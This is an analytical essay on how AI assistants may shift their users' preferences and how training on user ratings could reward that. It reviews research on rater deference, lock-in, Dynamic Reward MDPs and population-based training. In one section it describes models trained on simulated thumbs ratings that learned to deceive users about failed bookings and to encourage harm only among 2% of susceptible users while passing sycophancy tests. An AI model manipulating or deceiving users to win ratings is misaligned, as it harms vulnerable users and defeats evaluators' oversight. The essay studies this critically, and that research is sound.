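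A company can check whether departures contributed to a shift in ratings by comparing the first-month ratings of people who stayed with those of people who later left. If the groups' ratings differed from the start, departures account for some of the shift. The company could also pay former users to rate a sample of answers, though those willing to do so would probably be less dissatisfied than the rest.

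### Raters who see an AI's answer first

Paid raters who use AI assistants at home could bring the assistants' influence into the data. They could also ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice. Some companies and researchers show raters an AI's suggestion, hoping to save time.

Good evidence on the effect of AI suggestions comes from a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each, such as family influence or mistrust. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted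 on the screen.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |

Even when people were told that the suggestions came from AI, the figures stayed far from the unaided level. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers from the labels. Unaided raters found 4 excerpts in which speakers had based their vaccine decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19.

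The labels GPT-4 had influenced also made it look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced, although its own answers were the same in both cases.

Someone checking for the usual signs of good data would not have found the problem. Raters who saw suggestions agreed with each other more and felt more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group. They also didn't work faster, although speed was the main reason for giving them suggestions. We can't tell from this experiment whether the influenced labels were worse, because the themes were a matter of interpretation and there were no expert labels to compare them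 with. Some raters may have learned from GPT-4's suggestions how to apply an unfamiliar scheme.

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors, so they knew the correct answers. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Because everyone saw figures labelled as AI suggestions, the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

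When people had to enter the correct figure each time they rejected one of the AI's, they rejected fewer, because the extra work made them more inclined to accept what the AI said. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower. In the raw comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for people who didn't have to enter corrections. The same inclination would have done more harm if more of the AI's suggestions had been wrong.

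A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. If using assistants makes people more favourable to AI, it could also make them worse at checking AI's work. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes only once and did not vary them, so the experiment can't show whether this happens. People with more favourable attitudes may differ in other ways that affect how they check a table.

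Neither team had people choose the better of two chatbot answers, which is the task that matters most for RLHF. Deferring to a model's suggestion could easily reverse the majority's choice in that task. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer a, a model suggests b, and 40% of raters follow any suggestion. Only the other 60% use their own judgement, and if 60% of them prefer a, it receives 36% of the votes. The reward model would then learn the suggesting model's preference from data labelled as human feedback. The same would happen if raters privately consulted the same chatbot, though the company might not know.

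### Writing that returns as training text

Developers also train models on text from the internet, some of which people wrote with an assistant's help. This text affects what the next model learns as normal, even though it is not feedback. The autocomplete experiment by Jakesch and colleagues is direct evidence that an assistant's opinions can enter such text. Words that chatbots overuse have also become more common in recorded speech.

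The assistant changed people's posts more than their opinions, so a model trained on those posts would learn views that some of the writers did not hold. Unlike a rating, a post usually has no record of which assistant the writer used, so a developer can't easily separate text that an assistant influenced from the rest.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues tried to explain what happens when people and AI influence each other for a long time. They predict that if people learn from an AI that learns from people, a whole population may settle on a false belief. They call it lock-in when some beliefs or values become dominant and persist while the alternatives dwindle.

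In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a noisy measurement of it and combines their own evidence with the opinions they hear, giving more weight to confident ones. People hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from everyone. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂.

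Confidence grows because people count their own opinions twice. Suppose a user thinks the number is about 10. The AI absorbs her opinion and tells her that the number seems to be about 10. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes surer, and the AI then absorbs her greater confidence. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the outcome depends on whether this product is greater than 1:

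- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1, everyone eventually reaches the true value.
- If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, the group is certain to settle on a false one.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, the product of the three numbers is 1.44. Recycled confidence then grows exponentially while the evidence from people's own measurements grows linearly, so people never correct their early errors. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the recycled confidence decays.

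Qiu and colleagues call the threshold weak because 100 people would meet it if each gave the AI slightly more than a tenth of the weight they give themselves, and the AI did the same for each of them. But this assumes the AI counts each person's opinion as separate evidence. If it gave all 100 people together the weight of one trusted source, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The researchers partly acknowledge this, noting that people tend to discount individual opinions as a group gets larger. The model also leaves out conversations between people, and it concerns a belief with a right answer. A preference for warm replies has no right answer, though it could still spread in a similar way.

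The team then replaced the equations with 100 simulated people, each played by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for instance on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read everyone's opinions, and then they revised their own. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one topic, opinions started out balanced and ended at around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

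These results show that the loop can produce convergence in language models told to defer to an authority, but they are weak evidence about people. The simulated people received no new information from the world, and since one model played every part, they may have converged on that model's existing biases. The authority also read the group's opinions afresh each time rather than being retrained.

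### What happened after new GPT versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. A language model listed the ideas in each conversation, and the researchers arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is high if two ideas picked at random from users' messages are usually far apart on the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

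Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence for a feedback loop therefore comes mostly from what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. The researchers used a regression kink design, which fits a curve to the data on each side of a date and tests whether the slope changes abruptly there. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could examine. But at one of them, four of the six measures showed no significant downturn.

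They also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for the date, language and other differences. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after more version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Several things other than a feedback loop could explain the downturns. An event in the news or the calendar might have coincided with a switch, a serious possibility with only three dates. People may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. A new version may also be better at particular tasks and attract more requests for them. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the downturns occurred.

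Even if a new version did narrow what people wrote, this would not show that training on earlier users' data was the cause. The kink design tests how users respond to a new model, and they could respond the same way whether or not the model had learned anything from earlier users. To test the effect of that training, a company would have to train two versions, one with recent user data and one without, and assign them to users at random. In addition, WildChat records what people bring up in conversation, which is a poor guide to which answers they would prefer.

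### Losing variety without changing anyone's taste

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) describes a different loop, in which people's preferences stay the same but what they produce still becomes more alike. For example, a journalist whose politics are unusual for her profession can accept the AI's default article, spend effort telling it what she wants, or write the article herself. She weighs the effort each option takes against how far the article would end up from her own views, and picks the best trade-off.

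If she works with the AI, its output is a weighted average:

output = w × (what she conveyed) + (1 − w) × (the default), where w = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)

The variance σ_A² measures how wide a range of preferences the AI predicts, and σ_U² measures how vaguely the user has described hers. If both are 1, the article lands halfway between the default and what she conveyed. Many people accept something close to the default, so their articles vary less than their opinions do. The next AI trains on those articles and therefore predicts a narrower range. If σ_A² falls to 0.25, the same instructions move the article only a fifth of the way from the default to what she conveyed. She would have to be much more precise to get back to halfway, which takes about 2.3 times as much effort in this model, and at some point she may stop trying.

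Whether variety disappears depends on the people with the most unusual preferences. All output becomes identical after a finite number of rounds if everyone uses the AI, the effort of explaining oneself to it stays the same, and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the average. Without that limit on preferences, some people always find the default bad enough to correct, so output never becomes identical in a finite number of rounds, although variety may still shrink towards zero. If extreme preferences are common enough, variety doesn't shrink to zero. It can recover fully if explaining oneself to the AI becomes easier quickly enough.

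Castro and colleagues also prove that variety stays above some minimum if people can do the work themselves with a finite amount of effort. As the AI's output becomes more uniform, people with unusual preferences stop using it, and their unaided work brings variety back into the training data. In simulations this produced a cycle, because the improved AI attracted them back. This result assumes that developers keep collecting what those people write. But people who leave a chatbot also stop rating it, so ratings data lose the preferences that the chatbot served worst.

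Who supplies the extra data can matter more than how much there is. In one simulation, where preferences originally had a variance of 1, adding work from the most unusual 1% of people in each round kept the variance of the output at 0.57. Adding work from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05. The simulation concerned training text, so it doesn't show how many ratings from unusual users a reward model would need.

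In Castro and colleagues' model, the variety of what people write falls even though users' preferences never change. A fall in variety is therefore not enough to show that an assistant has changed its users' preferences. The researchers note that if AI output also changed people's preferences, variety could fall further than the model predicts.

### Checks that a team can run

The most useful check is to have people rate the same set of answer pairs every few months. The set might contain 200 pairs that differ in warmth, agreement with the user or length, and it should stay out of the training data. Some of the raters should be the same each time. Few people remain who have never used an assistant, so the team could create a control group by paying randomly chosen users to stop for a month. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for two weeks in their study of loneliness.

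| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Users' choices on the fixed pairs change, and those of people who paused do not | The assistant has changed what its users reward |
| Both groups' choices change by the same amount | News, fashion or other AI products have affected everyone, or an earlier effect of the assistant has outlasted the pause |
| Each returning person's choices hold steady, but the overall average changes | Different people are now giving ratings |
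| Choices on the fixed pairs hold steady, but ratings of new answers change | The answers, the questions or the rating screen have changed |

A study that asks people to rate the same pair of answers twice would need enough people to distinguish a real change from ordinary inconsistency. If 20% of people switch their choice on a given pair for no lasting reason, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points on the net change. Even a real change in ratings may not mean that people want different things from an assistant, because they may mark down an old answer after getting used to better ones.

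The team can also split its existing labels by how much each rater uses AI, and train a separate reward model on each part. If both models pick the same answers from a new set of candidates, any difference between the raters is too small to affect that choice. If they pick different answers, the difference matters in practice, but the assistant may not have caused it, since people who choose to use AI heavily may already have had different preferences. The team could find out whether the assistant caused it by asking raters to use the assistant for a randomly chosen number of weeks before they start labelling. To measure the effect of suggested labels, the team can hide the suggestions from a random tenth of raters and compare their labels with everyone else's.

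To compare new with long-term users, the team should follow people who joined at the same time and record the session number with every rating. The company can use Kirk and colleagues' two trials as a template if it randomly assigns people to one session or many and questions both groups at the same points. The team can then tell whether the same people rate a style lower as they use it more, which means they are tiring of it, or whether the average changes only because some people stop rating.

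Finally, the team can collect delayed ratings by asking a random half of users to rate a conversation at once and the other half a week later. Each user is asked only once, because people asked twice might repeat their first answer to be consistent. The team also has to track who doesn't reply, because satisfied users may be more willing to rate a week-old conversation. If the delayed ratings are lower, either the conversation's appeal wore off or people acted on the advice and found it was bad. If they are just as high, the advice may have been good, or the assistant may have changed users' minds in a way that lasted. The team would have to check the advice itself to find out which.

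## Whether training rewards an assistant for changing its users

Suppose talking to a warm assistant makes people fonder of warm replies. The developer may have made it warm for an unrelated reason, such as a house style that called for friendly prose, in which case the change in users is a side effect. But users who have grown fonder of warm replies may also rate them higher. If training rewards the assistant for those higher ratings, it will strengthen whatever behavior changed users' preferences, and the assistant's influence will grow because it raises reward.

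Neither case requires the assistant to intend anything. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely if high reward followed it, whether the reward came from a better answer or a more easily pleased user. The distinction still matters to developers because a side effect could push users in any direction and might vanish the next time the assistant's style changes. Influence that training has selected pushes users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and better training methods should make it more effective.

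An incentive can also exist without having any effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system actually does it. For example, a program could always score better by memorising the answers to its final test, but the incentive stays hidden because nobody shows it the test during training. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's evaluations would otherwise have developed. This includes side effects, so an incentive in their sense does not mean that the influence itself raises the reward.

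### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions. At each step the system observes a state s and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps, all scored by the same reward function R.

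The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues gives the person a state as well. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as the conversation so far.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects how she evaluates the system's actions.
- A, the actions available to the system, such as possible replies.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
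- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

A reply can therefore move the conversation along and may also change the person who will judge the next reply. Each version of the person can give the same action a different score, and the model does not specify which score to use. If no policy is best according to every version of the person that could come about, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

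Carroll and colleagues show that an ordinary MDP can always treat the person's mind as one more part of the world, but only after somebody has decided how to score a whole sequence of events. The most natural way is to score each action by the preferences the person has at that moment. This is already a choice about whose judgement counts, and it is risky.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's example shows why. He does not want to see conspiracy theories, but in the model, showing them to him makes him a believer who wants them by the next step. Doing nothing returns him to his original self. The scores below come from the paper's mathematically identical example of Diana and her AI trainer.

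| Action | Score from the original Bob | Score from the believing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Under the real-time reward objective, the Bob of each moment scores that moment's action, and the system maximises the total:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to the last step.

The original Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100. From then on the believing Bob does the scoring, and every further theory earns +100.

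| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influence loses over one or two steps and wins over any longer horizon. (One table in the paper's appendix lists it as optimal at every horizon, which these totals contradict.) In general, if the first influencing action costs c, each later one earns g, and doing nothing earns n per step, influence wins when

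H > (c + g) / (g − n).

For Bob this is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. If Bob gave the theories only +20 once he believed them, influencing him would produce a higher total score only after more than 12 steps. A smaller gain delays this point but does not remove it. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two possible reward functions, no randomness and no way back to the first reward function. In these cases, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person whenever her long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it.

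Defending the system on the grounds that Bob is happier by the end assumes that the believing Bob's +100 and the original Bob's −100 are on the same scale. The result also depends on who sets the scores. The original Bob might say that his objection should grow with the number of years he would spend as a believer, which would cancel the advantage of influence. The believing Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would never agree.

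The same objective can even favour a change that every version of the person dislikes. In another of the paper's examples, a person begins in a state where she scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence moves her into a state where she scores both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by five points, but over three steps the reward for inaction totals 15, while the reward for constant influence totals 0 + 20 + 20 = 40. Similarly, an assistant trained on star or thumbs ratings would collect more reward by making its users more generous raters, even if they would all have preferred to be left alone.

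Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already optimise something close to real-time reward. These systems are rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

### Holding people to their first preferences

An obvious remedy is the initial reward objective, which scores every step with R_θ₀, the reward function the person had at the start. If Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, the system never tries to interest him in them.

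If Bob is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the same objective rewards the system for continuing to show him theories. If he loses interest by chance, the system does best by winning him back, because the reward still reflects the preferences he had as a believer. This is reward lock-in, an incentive to hold a person to the preferences they had when the reward was learned. It concerns one person and one system, whereas Qiu and colleagues studied the lock-in of a whole population's beliefs.

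An assistant can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them from trying things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first cares only about delivering plates but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has an incentive to block access to the onions, even when using them would raise the score, because a player who enjoyed onions would deliver fewer plates. Similarly, an assistant trained on a user's taste for answers without explanations might do best by never giving her an explanation she could learn to like.

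Retraining on fresh preferences may not help. If the system has kept Bob a believer, he will report the same preferences when the developer asks again, so the new reward function will match the old one.

The initial reward objective, which scores outcomes by a person's original preferences, can also reward a system for changing those preferences, even though it ignores what they become. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The objective uses his original preferences, so the system encourages him to become a poet and remain one, although he rates every step −10 once he is one.

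### How far ahead training looks

Bob's case suggests that short horizons are safer, and they do remove some incentives to influence users. If a form of influence takes ten steps, it never occurs in five-step training episodes, so training can't reward it. Other forms are possible in a short episode but don't increase total reward before it ends, as with Bob over two steps.

Some influence, however, is rewarded immediately but does harm later. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will favor the headline, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to show habit-forming sequences of videos, which it could not have learned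 from single clicks.

Influence can become optimal as the horizon grows, then stop being optimal as it grows further. In one of the paper's worked examples, influence has a high initial cost and its benefit shrinks with each step, so it is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. In another, artificial example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon but not at any even one. A developer therefore can't assume that a horizon that removes one harmful incentive will remove the others.

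It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Imagine a video site that chooses one recommendation at a time, with no planning, but scores each choice by how long the user's whole session lasts:

1. The site trains a model to predict session length from the user's history and the next video.
2. It recommends whichever video has the longest predicted session.
3. It collects data on the new sessions, retrains the model and repeats.

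Each new round of predictions reflects how the improved recommender will behave for the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating these steps leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Real sites rarely meet this condition, since predictions are imperfect and audiences change. Still, the length of time a metric covers can matter more than the number of steps in each training episode.

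### Eight notions of alignment

No horizon is safe in general, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts. The table applies each one to Bob, who starts as his original self, and to Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Notion | Who scores the system's actions | Shows Bob the theories? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, over three steps or more | No |
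| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
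| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto | No | No |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence users. In Bob's case, it favours influence even over a single step, because it judges the theories by the preferences he has after they persuade him. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid influencing either man, and they do so by recommending inaction. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so every notion that keeps the theories from Bob also fails to make Diana more energetic. A privileged reward can get both cases right, but only if someone decides in advance to trust the preferences of the original Bob and the energetic Diana.

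ParetoUD was the researchers' attempt to permit some influence without judging which kinds are legitimate. A policy π qualifies if every version of the person expects at least as much from it as from doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ.

The system picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved on for one version of the person without making another version worse off. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Such agreement is rare in the paper's examples. In many settings only inaction would qualify, and a company that found this true of its assistant would have to ask whether to offer it at all.

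These results come from toy examples in which the researchers know every version of the person and how she will change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. However, the difficulty would remain even if developers knew their users perfectly.

Ordinary RLHF does not match any row exactly. Raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their preferences, which resembles final reward. If we count the whole reply as one step, the same procedure looks myopic. Adding up the thumbs ratings a user gives after each turn of a long conversation would be closer to real-time reward, and training over long conversations against a reward model learned beforehand would be closer to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues present these comparisons as informal. In practice, a reward model combines the judgements of many people at many moments.

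### Early experiments on hidden incentives

Before anyone tested this on chatbots, Krueger and colleagues studied a broader effect in small simulations. They introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a system's behaviour causes in its own inputs. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its readers like or by driving some of them away. Either might make clicks easier to predict, so the recommender's accuracy would rise even though it had not improved at the original task.

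One experiment tested when training reveals such an incentive by having a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 points per round, and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers trained the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperation would mean that it had learned to give up reward now for better conditions later, which stands in for learning to change users.

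With ordinary training, the program defected as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, large populations often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better when the method compared them, so the method copied them. In three of five runs, a program trained with a different method, which has no population and also ignores future reward, ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

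Companies do something similar when they try several versions of an assistant on users and build on the one with the best results. OpenAI, for instance, relied partly on such a comparison when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. If the comparison lasts long enough for a version to change its users, choosing between versions could favour influence on users that the training of each version did not reward. Nobody has shown that this happens with assistants, but the simulation shows that training with a short horizon does not rule it out.

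Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top story interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. In most runs, a single type of reader eventually dominated the audience. Because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation, the finding is only that population-based training enlarged them, and it did so only for recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%. Less accurate recommenders caused less shift with population-based training than without it.

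As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's investment went to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well on the simulated news site. In the 2022 recommender simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, training for long-term engagement made users' tastes converge, which is further evidence that the time horizon of the training objective matters.

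### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation, in which simulated users described a personal problem, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to do something risky, or raised a political topic. Other language models played the users and rated the replies.

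In each round of training, the model held a batch of conversations and the simulated users scored them. The researchers then trained the model to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only separate good and bad examples, as thumbs ratings provide, rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

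At first, all the simulated users in a given setting rewarded some kind of bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few cycles. It endorsed harmful wishes, agreed with extreme political views, and hid failed bookings from users who couldn't see the failures for themselves. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

A model can be expected to learn what every user rewards, so the researchers changed the personal-problem conversations so that only a minority of users would reward harmful encouragement and the rest would rate it poorly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions, giving them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate replies. It still did so when the descriptions contained no explicit mention of gullibility.

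Training can reward harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users rate it highly. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 to harmful encouragement and −1 to good advice, while everyone else does the reverse. An assistant that gives everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.96, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. An assistant that gives harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users and good advice to everyone else earns 1, the maximum. This is only 0.04 more than it would earn by giving everyone good advice, but nothing in the reward offsets the gain.

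Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. These tests don't contain the cues the model has learned to respond to. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations it taught the model to talk users out of booking instead of announcing false bookings.

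Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even where that meant misreading what the user had said. Some of it explicitly discussed manipulating people for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it produced its answer, so these passages may not show intent. Rewarding the harmful replies was enough to produce them, whether or not the model intended to manipulate anyone.

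### Gaming feedback or changing preferences?

Williams and colleagues call the behavior their models learned "feedback gaming". They thought an existing term, "feedback tampering", better suited deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing someone's preferences or values. Their models instead exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. For example, the researchers had designed some users to reward encouragement, and no conversation made those users more susceptible in the next.

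The researchers concede that some of these cases could be described mathematically as changes to the user's reward function, much as in Bob's case. The conversations about risky decisions come closest to this. The user was undecided, the model's reply influenced what she did, and the simulation gave her a pleasant experience if she took the risk, which raised her later ratings. Training therefore rewarded the model for changing a user's choice. But the researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and a user's choice could change without her preferences changing.

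The experiment is good evidence for one part of the argument, that optimising for ratings can produce behaviour that exploits the rater, without anyone designing it and despite the model's earlier safety training. It doesn't show whether training would also produce influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later, as in Bob's case. The researchers tried episodes of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the result is weak evidence either way.

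They did not use real people, which would have been expensive and, given the subjects, hard to justify ethically. They argue that their simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real people, since 2% was enough. They also cite an experiment from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The evaluators' errors show that models can game real people's feedback, but not that those people's preferences changed.

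### What could strengthen the incentive in deployed assistants

When a developer trains on ratings of single replies, the assistant gets no credit for what a user will want next week. That rules out changing a user slowly for a later reward, as in Bob's example, at least within a training run. Training could still reward influence that takes effect before the user rates the reply, such as convincing her that she was right in a quarrel.

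Longer training episodes could reward an assistant for changing its users only if the reward depended on people's reactions. If an assistant is trained on hour-long programming tasks and automatic tests score its code, changing a user's tastes would not increase its reward. It might if the assistant is trained on the same user's ratings over twenty conversations.

The effect then depends largely on what the developer measures over that time. In the four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm assistant's appeal faded while people's sadness at the end of the conversations grew. Training on satisfaction late in the month would therefore reward warmth less, but training on whether people came back might reward it more, if that sadness reflects attachment and attachment brings people back. OpenAI promised to take a longer view after withdrawing its update, but this could reward dependence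 if the company measured retention rather than satisfaction. As with the video site, a retention metric could have this effect even if training scored one reply at a time.

Memory adds a separate risk because it can let an assistant exploit weaknesses particular to one user. A paid rater is usually a stranger to the model, so training on paid ratings can teach it to exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant can know a great deal about its own user, and the model in their simulation relied on such background to find the 2% of users it targeted. Memory also lets an assistant keep influencing a user from one conversation to the next, though training would reinforce this only if the reward covered both conversations.

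Besides OpenAI's account of training on thumbs ratings, Williams and colleagues cite published accounts of chatbot companies that repeatedly deploy a model, collect users' reactions and retrain it. They name engagement as one of the commercial attractions of this approach. These accounts show that user feedback reaches training, but not that a major general-purpose assistant is trained on user retention over weeks, or that training has selected any assistant for its effect on users' preferences.

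A simulation could test the missing step. Researchers would give simulated users preferences that conversations can change, and save a copy of each user before the conversations begin. They would train one model on ratings from the users after they had changed, and another on ratings of the same replies from the saved copies. The second model couldn't raise its reward by changing users, because the copies giving the ratings would stay the same. If the first model changed users more than the second did, and in the direction that raised its ratings, training would have selected the influence. The influence would be a side effect if both models changed users equally. Repeating the test with episodes of different lengths would show how long episodes must be before the incentive starts to matter.

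## Deciding which preferences to train on

A team that finds its assistant has changed what users reward still has to decide whether to train the next model on what those users now want. For example, a pupil used to want only the answers to his algebra problems. After a term with an assistant that also showed its working, he prefers replies that include the working. The woman with the close friend used to like replies that mentioned her friend's side of a quarrel. After months with an assistant that always took her side, she marks such replies down. The assistant caused both changes, and both affect ratings, but most people would want the next model to follow only the pupil's new preference.

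### Earlier, current or considered preferences

A developer could train on the preferences people had before they used the assistant. The best argument for this is that the assistant had no part in forming those preferences, so training wouldn't reward it for making people easier to please. The main difficulty is that people's preferences change as they learn. A pupil who used to prefer bare answers would keep getting them even after that preference changed, and training could create reward lock-in, the incentive to hold people to their old preferences. It is also unclear how far back to go. If someone has used chatbots since 2023, an older model may already have influenced the preferences they had last year.

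A user's current preferences are those of the person who will use the next model, and she may know things she didn't know a year ago. A company that overrules her on the grounds that its product has spoiled her judgement is being presumptuous, and it could dismiss any complaint the same way. But if the company follows her current preferences, it judges the assistant by a standard the assistant helped to set. If she has come to prefer agreement, she will get even more of it, and the company's data will show her as satisfied.

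The remaining option is to train on what people would endorse on reflection. This handles both cases well. The pupil would probably stand by his new taste if he knew how he had acquired it. The woman probably would not stand by hers once she learned that the assistant would have sided with her whatever she had done. But nobody can observe what she would endorse on reflection. Somebody has to decide what to tell her, who should tell her and how long she should think about it, and a persuasive explanation could change her mind again. Different procedures may produce different verdicts, so the developer's choice of procedure partly determines the result.

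Considered preferences are the best of the three to aim for, but earlier and current preferences are much easier to collect, and the available technical methods mostly rely on them.

### Giving recent labels more weight

Non-stationary DPO, the method that Son and colleagues proposed, favours current preferences. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method from the PRISM-X study, by giving each comparison a weight that depends on its date. Training minimises the sum, over all comparisons i, of

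−γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × log σ(r(aᵢ) − r(bᵢ)).

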